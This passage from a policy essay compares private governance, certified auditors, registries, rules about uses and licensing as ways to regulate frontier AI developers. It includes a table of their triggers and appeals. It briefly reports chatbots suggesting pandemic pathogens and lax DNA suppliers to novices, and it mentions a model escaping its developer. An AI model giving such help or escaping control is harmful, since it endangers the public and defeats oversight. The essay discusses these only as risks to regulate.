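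*Putting Private Governance into Action*, from Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a system that a developer could leave at any time, losing only its protection from lawsuits. Nobody could therefore stop Larch's release on Monday, and the private body's influence over Larch depends on how much that protection is worth.

Legal protection may not be worth enough to keep a developer following the private body's rules. In the earlier example of a possible catastrophe, the developer expected to pay $100 million, so protection would save it at most that amount if the harm came from a customer's misuse. In another example, a month's delay cost Larch $500 million. If the private body insisted on a month of further tests, Larch would be $400 million better off giving up its protection and releasing the model on time. Protection from smaller, more frequent lawsuits would add value, but it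 would have to be worth at least another $400 million to change that result.

Ball's plan therefore does little about catastrophes too large for a company to pay for. He suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. *Liability for Misuse of Models* argues that some such limit is necessary. It also recommends that the private bodies put up money that they would lose if they certified carelessly, because the loss of future business might not deter them enough.

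An essay in The Dispatch argues that companies will join private governance only if they fear lawsuits, which gives the plan's supporters a reason to leave a bad liability system unreformed. It also raises the concern that officials would stop trying to understand the technology themselves. Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, calls the plan strong but sees limits to it if AI becomes transformative or security concerns dominate AI development.

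When the LessWrong writer asked for a precedent, Ball named AIM, a London Stock Exchange market for smaller companies. Private advisers there compete for the work of checking companies, and they report breaches to the exchange. But a company cannot list its shares on AIM without an adviser, so the advisers' approval is much more like a license than like the optional certificates in Ball's plan.

### Auditors with government certificates

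Ball moved closer to this model in June 2026, in an essay for Hyperdimensional published shortly before he joined OpenAI. He proposed that government-certified auditors check whether each leading company is following its own safety and security framework, which several states already require it to publish. The auditors would also examine how companies use AI to develop more powerful AI. Separate auditors could cover hacking, biological risks and internal AI research.

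Ball prefers private auditors to a government agency because they could offer much higher salaries, buy computing power quickly and develop new methods, such as continuous audits carried out partly by AI. He also thinks other countries might trust private auditors more than a US agency, and that this trust could spare American companies some duplicate reviews.

One objection is that a company would write the rules for its own audit. Suppose a company called Larch promises ten kinds of tests in its framework and performs nine, while a competitor promises three and performs all three. Larch fails its audit even though it tested its model more thoroughly, and the easiest way for it to pass the next one is to promise fewer tests.

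Ball calls this a legitimate criticism. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading companies are best placed to try, and that they will improve their frameworks through experience. Auditors who saw inside several companies might eventually agree on the best practices, and they or a government agency could then write a common standard. This is a reasonable way to learn, but in the meantime auditors would need some way to object when a company promises too little in its framework.

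If Larch's framework promised the biological tests, its auditor could refuse certification because Larch had skipped them. Ball leaves the consequences open. The government could protect certified companies from lawsuits, or buy AI only from them. Even without a legal requirement, Ball expects that few large businesses would use models from an uncertified company, which might also struggle to find insurance. But he says the government could require the largest companies to be certified to "participate in the AI field." Larch could then not legally sell any of its models without a certificate. This would be a license for the company, with a private examiner, although Ball is a prominent critic of licensing.

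Legislators have begun to adopt the idea. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Whether that amounts to licensing depends on what the overseers could do about a bad report. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot program with up to five private verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them. A California bill that offered protection from lawsuits failed.

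AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers under these schemes, and prefers compulsory insurance. A smaller change would be to pay verifiers from Guha and colleagues' common fund, especially if the government also assigned them. Larch would then lose the freedom to choose its verifier, which is what makes private regulation attractive to companies.

### Rules about uses

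A government could also regulate how people use AI models rather than the models themselves, as Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended to the Senate in 2023. Guha and colleagues make a similar argument about biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four possible pandemic pathogens, explained how to make them and named DNA suppliers unlikely to check orders. Guha and colleagues found much the same information on Wikipedia.

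Making a biological weapon is already illegal, and it takes a laboratory and materials as well as information. Guha and colleagues therefore suggest investigating laboratories that don't belong to an industry consortium for gene synthesis, and auditing the contractors that make pathogens. Unlike a license for American developers, these checks would work whether the criminal had used Larch's model, a free foreign model or a library.

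The extra safeguards that several companies added in 2025 suggest that the comparison with Wikipedia is now out of date. As models become more capable, checks on laboratories become more urgent, but relying on those checks alone also becomes riskier, because one careless supplier might be enough to defeat them.

The main objection is that many dangerous uses have no such checkpoint. Someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network doesn't need to order anything from a supplier. The law can punish the attacker afterwards, if the police can find them. If a model escapes from its developer, there may be no user to punish. Ball (2025) does not oppose rules about uses, but considers even well-designed ones insufficient and warns that they can easily become onerous. A hospital, a bank and a school might each have to comply with different rules for the same model, although none of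 them could fix a fault in it.

Rules about how a model is used can also require licenses. The FDA, for instance, can block the sale of a medical device that contains Larch's model, but it can't stop Larch from releasing the model to everybody else.

### When a substitute becomes a license

Many of the critics' proposals keep some of the requirements found in licensing proposals but leave out the power to refuse a license. The licensing framework that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published in 2023, for example, would have required registration, testing before deployment, incident reporting and audits, and would have given an independent body the power to grant licenses.

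The table compares the substitutes with two licensing designs. Its last column lists what a developer could do about an unfavorable decision, including appeals that a law would have to create.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence | Power to block a release | Possible appeal or way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment license | Wide release of a frontier model | Government agency | Proof that the model meets safety standards | Yes | Hearing or court |
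| *Certified Safe* certificate | Normally, training with more than 10^26 FLOP | Government agency | Plans, predictions and test results at each stage | Yes, and the agency can pause training | Hearing or court |
| Registry | Deployment of a model above a threshold | Government office | Description of the model | Only if the developer fails to register or deceives the office | Correct the entry, or go to court |
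| Incident reporting | Harm or dangerous behavior | Agency that collects reports | Reports from companies and users | No | None needed |
| Supervised audits | Set by law | Independent auditor | Company records and tests | Only if the law makes release depend on the result | Complaint to the auditors' supervisor |
| Regulatory markets | Working in a regulated field | Licensed private regulator | Whatever the regulator requires to meet public goals | If the regulator requires approval | Change regulators |
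| Ball's 2025 plan | Developer chooses to join | Licensed private body | Yearly audit against the body's standards | No, but the developer can lose legal protection | Change bodies or leave |
| Ball's 2026 plan | Being a leading AI company | Certified private auditor | Audit against the company's own framework | If certification is compulsory | Complaint to the certifying agency |
| Voluntary test period | Developer offers a model with new abilities | CAISI tests, the developer decides | Test results | No | Decline to take part |
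| Rules about uses | A particular use | Existing regulators and courts | Depends on the use | No, but a regulator may block the use | Existing procedures |

A short amendment could turn several of these substitutes into licenses. A registry becomes a license if an entry counts only once an official has accepted it, as happens in practice with China's filing system. Compulsory certification also works as a license. Guha and colleagues call the usual categories of regulation malleable for this reason.

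A refusal by a private body might also be harder to challenge than one by an agency. The constitutional safeguards for license applicants restrain the government and might not protect Larch from an auditor that withheld a compulsory certificate without explanation. A law that gave private auditors this power would need to require written reasons and provide an appeal. Changing auditors would help only if another one was available before Larch's competitors caught up.

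The grounds for refusing a model matter as much as the power to refuse it. Suppose Larch had run all the biological tests, reported truthfully that the model gave novices some help, and released it because its own framework allowed that much risk. A registry would have no reason to remove the model, and an auditor who only compared Larch's conduct with its framework would have to certify the company. A licensing agency, or a private regulator enforcing a goal set by the government, could still refuse if it judged the risk to the public too high. Either would then have to defend a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, based on tests that cannot measure the risk precisely.
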